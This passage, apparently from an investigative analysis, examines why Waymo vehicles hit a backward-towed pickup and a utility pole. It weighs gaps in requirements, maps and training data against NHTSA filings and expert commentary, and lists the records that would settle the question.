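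An outsider could search for tows without such a label. Waymo's motion data give each vehicle's position, heading and velocity ten times a second. A car normally travels almost exactly in the direction it faces. The Phoenix pickup was travelling backwards with its body turned by perhaps 20 degrees, so its heading and direction of travel would have differed by about 160 degrees for the whole journey. A reversing car shows a similar difference, but only briefly and at low speed. A search for vehicles that maintain this difference for several seconds at more than 20 mph should find most backward tows, provided that the annotators marked the front of each vehicle correctly.

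The motion data probably don't include a tow like the Phoenix pickup's. They cover about 570 hours, or some 11,000 miles at an average of 20 mph. If a fleet meets such a tow once in ten million miles, the chance of finding one in that sample is about 1 in 900. The real chance may be higher, because Waymo chose the recordings for interesting encounters between road users.

Collections of rare scenes are slightly more likely to include a tow. CODA, from 2022, contains about 1,500 scenes with unusual objects, but its boxes mark objects in camera images and do not show whether a vehicle stays at an angle. In 2025 Waymo released about 4,000 short recordings of situations that it says make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. The recordings include camera video and are grouped under headings such as construction, debris and special vehicles, but they have no boxes around individual objects,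 so someone would have to watch them to find a tow. A collection released in 2025 also does not show what data the company had in December 2023.

Public data cannot show what Waymo trained on, because the company releases only a small selection of what it records, and its internal labels may be much finer than the published ones. If the public data included a pickup at an angle, Waymo must have had that recording, but it might have left it out of the training data or given it hardly any weight. Finding no such pickup would be expected even if Waymo had hundreds of these recordings.

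### The pole

| Explanation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Waymo does not date its map specification and may have added the rule on poles after the crash | The software already rated objects by a damage score, and Waymo's engineers had proposed a height check in 2016 |
| Requirement too general | A rule on hard road edges may have described kerbs and not alleys without them | Waymo states exactly where the line belongs, between the object and the driveable surface |
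| Missing examples | A learned score may have had little to learn from, since drivers rarely hit poles | Utility poles stand along many American streets |
| Unmet requirement | Waymo changed the map so that it "meets Waymo specifications" | Waymo mentions no specification for the damage score |

The claim fits the pole less well. Waymo was certainly recording poles, and the detailed lidar labels it added to its Open Dataset in 2022 include a "pole" class. Those labels contain no damage score, so they cannot show whether the software had been trained on the damage a pole can do to a car. But the system already accounted for the possibility that an object might be harmful to hit, and it gave this pole the wrong damage score.

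The map most likely failed to meet an existing requirement. The remark about specifications supports this, as does the timing, because Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash. A team can correct a map that quickly if it already has a rule to follow. But Waymo could also have drawn a line around the poles in one alley as an emergency measure and written the rule later.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much these clues should change a reader's estimate. Suppose that before reading the filing, a reader thinks the rule is equally likely to have come before or after the crash. Suppose also that Waymo had a 60 per cent chance of using the phrase about specifications if the rule was old, and a 20 per cent chance if it was new. The phrase then raises the odds of an old rule to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the same-day start is one and a half times as likely with an old rule, the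 odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. A reader who thinks a lawyer would have chosen the same words either way should stay close to 50 per cent.

This concerns only the map. A wrong setting, a learned component trained on too few suitable examples, or a misclassified pole could still explain the damage score. Waymo might therefore have both broken its own rule on maps and had a gap in its data.

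### The blank field for the cause

Waymo entered "NR" for the cause in both Phoenix filings. Its later filings suggest that it did so for a mundane reason, not because it did not know the cause or was hiding it.

Waymo also left the cause field empty in its school bus report, which NHTSA has published. Yet Waymo names the software release that brought out the behaviour, and the change to prediction behind it, in the defect description on the same form. In the report on construction zones, Waymo writes that it restricted freeway driving until it could identify the "root causes", and it again leaves the field blank. Waymo apparently leaves this field empty whether or not it knows the cause, so the blanks in the Phoenix filings are not evidence for any of the four explanations.

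### The same test on the other cases

The requirements probably covered most of the other seven cases at least partly. Cruise did not expect its cars to hit a city bus under any conditions. State law specifies what to do at a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars had begun to do it. Waymo had identified collisions with gates and chains as a weakness before NHTSA asked about them.

The flood case is harder to judge. Waymo reports that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water, so someone had anticipated flooded roads and given the software a way to represent them. A requirement to stop for such water on faster roads may have been missing, or engineers may have deliberately made stopping there a last resort.

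In the case of the hidden officer, the most likely cause seems to be a requirement that was too general. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its system did not adequately retain an instruction to stop once the officer was out of view, and the company has linked only one collision to this fault. A requirement such as "obey people directing traffic" would cover this situation but would not state how long an instruction lasts.

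NHTSA had also named some of these situations by June 2024, when it listed unauthorised driving in construction zones and failure to follow people directing traffic among the behaviours it was investigating. By 2026 Waymo almost certainly had some requirement on each, although important details may have been missing.

The pickup is therefore the best case for the claim among the nine, and it is a poor model for the rest.

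### Waymo, NHTSA and Koopman

Waymo attributes the pickup collisions to a rare scenario. The way the pickup was towed was rare, and engineers cannot foresee every way of towing a vehicle badly, but vehicles that block part of a lane are common.

NHTSA judges the car by what a competent driver would do, as in its remark about clearly visible objects that such a driver would avoid. This standard applies whether or not an engineer had thought of the object. It is a sensible way to judge a car on a public road, but it doesn't help much in finding the fault, because a car can fail the standard under any of the four explanations.

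Koopman mainly questions the checks before release, asking how the low damage score got past them. This is a strong question about the pole, an ordinary object that Waymo could have tested at any time. It is weaker for the pickup, because a reviewer can't easily spot a tow that nobody has described. Koopman's remark to ABC15 about systems that show "false confidence" when they lack a suitable example fits the pickup better, although he was not speaking about that crash.

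The three views are compatible, and the real conflict is over how much a company may excuse by calling a scene rare.

### The records that would decide it

Waymo should have most of the records needed to choose between the explanations:

- The requirements for prediction and the map specification, in the versions that applied on the day of each crash.
- A description of the training data behind the software then in use, with the number of towed vehicles at each angle and the source of the damage scores.
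- The test results for that software, including the pass marks and whether any test involved an angled tow or a pullover beside a pole.
- The change records for the releases of 20 December 2023 and 29 May 2024, with the reason for each change.
- The cars' logs, which would show the forecast for the pickup and the type and score that perception gave the pole.

NHTSA asked for much of this in June 2024. It requested the causes of each incident, the "failure mechanism(s)" behind each behaviour, and every related test and analysis, including drafts. It also asked for the criteria Waymo used to assess "prediction performance". But it did not ask for the training data by name in any of its eleven requests.

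Waymo's answers to NHTSA are not public, and they may cover the pole much better than the pickup. NHTSA defined the relevant collisions as contact with "a stationary object or vehicle". Waymo could have read "stationary" as applying to both "object" and "vehicle", which would exclude a pickup being towed down the road. The agency's question about normally stationary objects would not cover a pickup either. Shepardson reports that NHTSA cited two recalls when it closed the investigation. Neither was the recall over the pickup.

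The date when Waymo first required a hard road edge in front of such poles would nearly settle the question for the alley map. The pickup case needs at least two records, one showing what the training data held and one showing whether a learned component made the forecast. If a learned component made it and the data held few or no tows at an angle, missing examples were very probably the cause. That explanation now fits best, but it would be wrong if the data held plenty of such tows or if engineers had written the motion model by hand.
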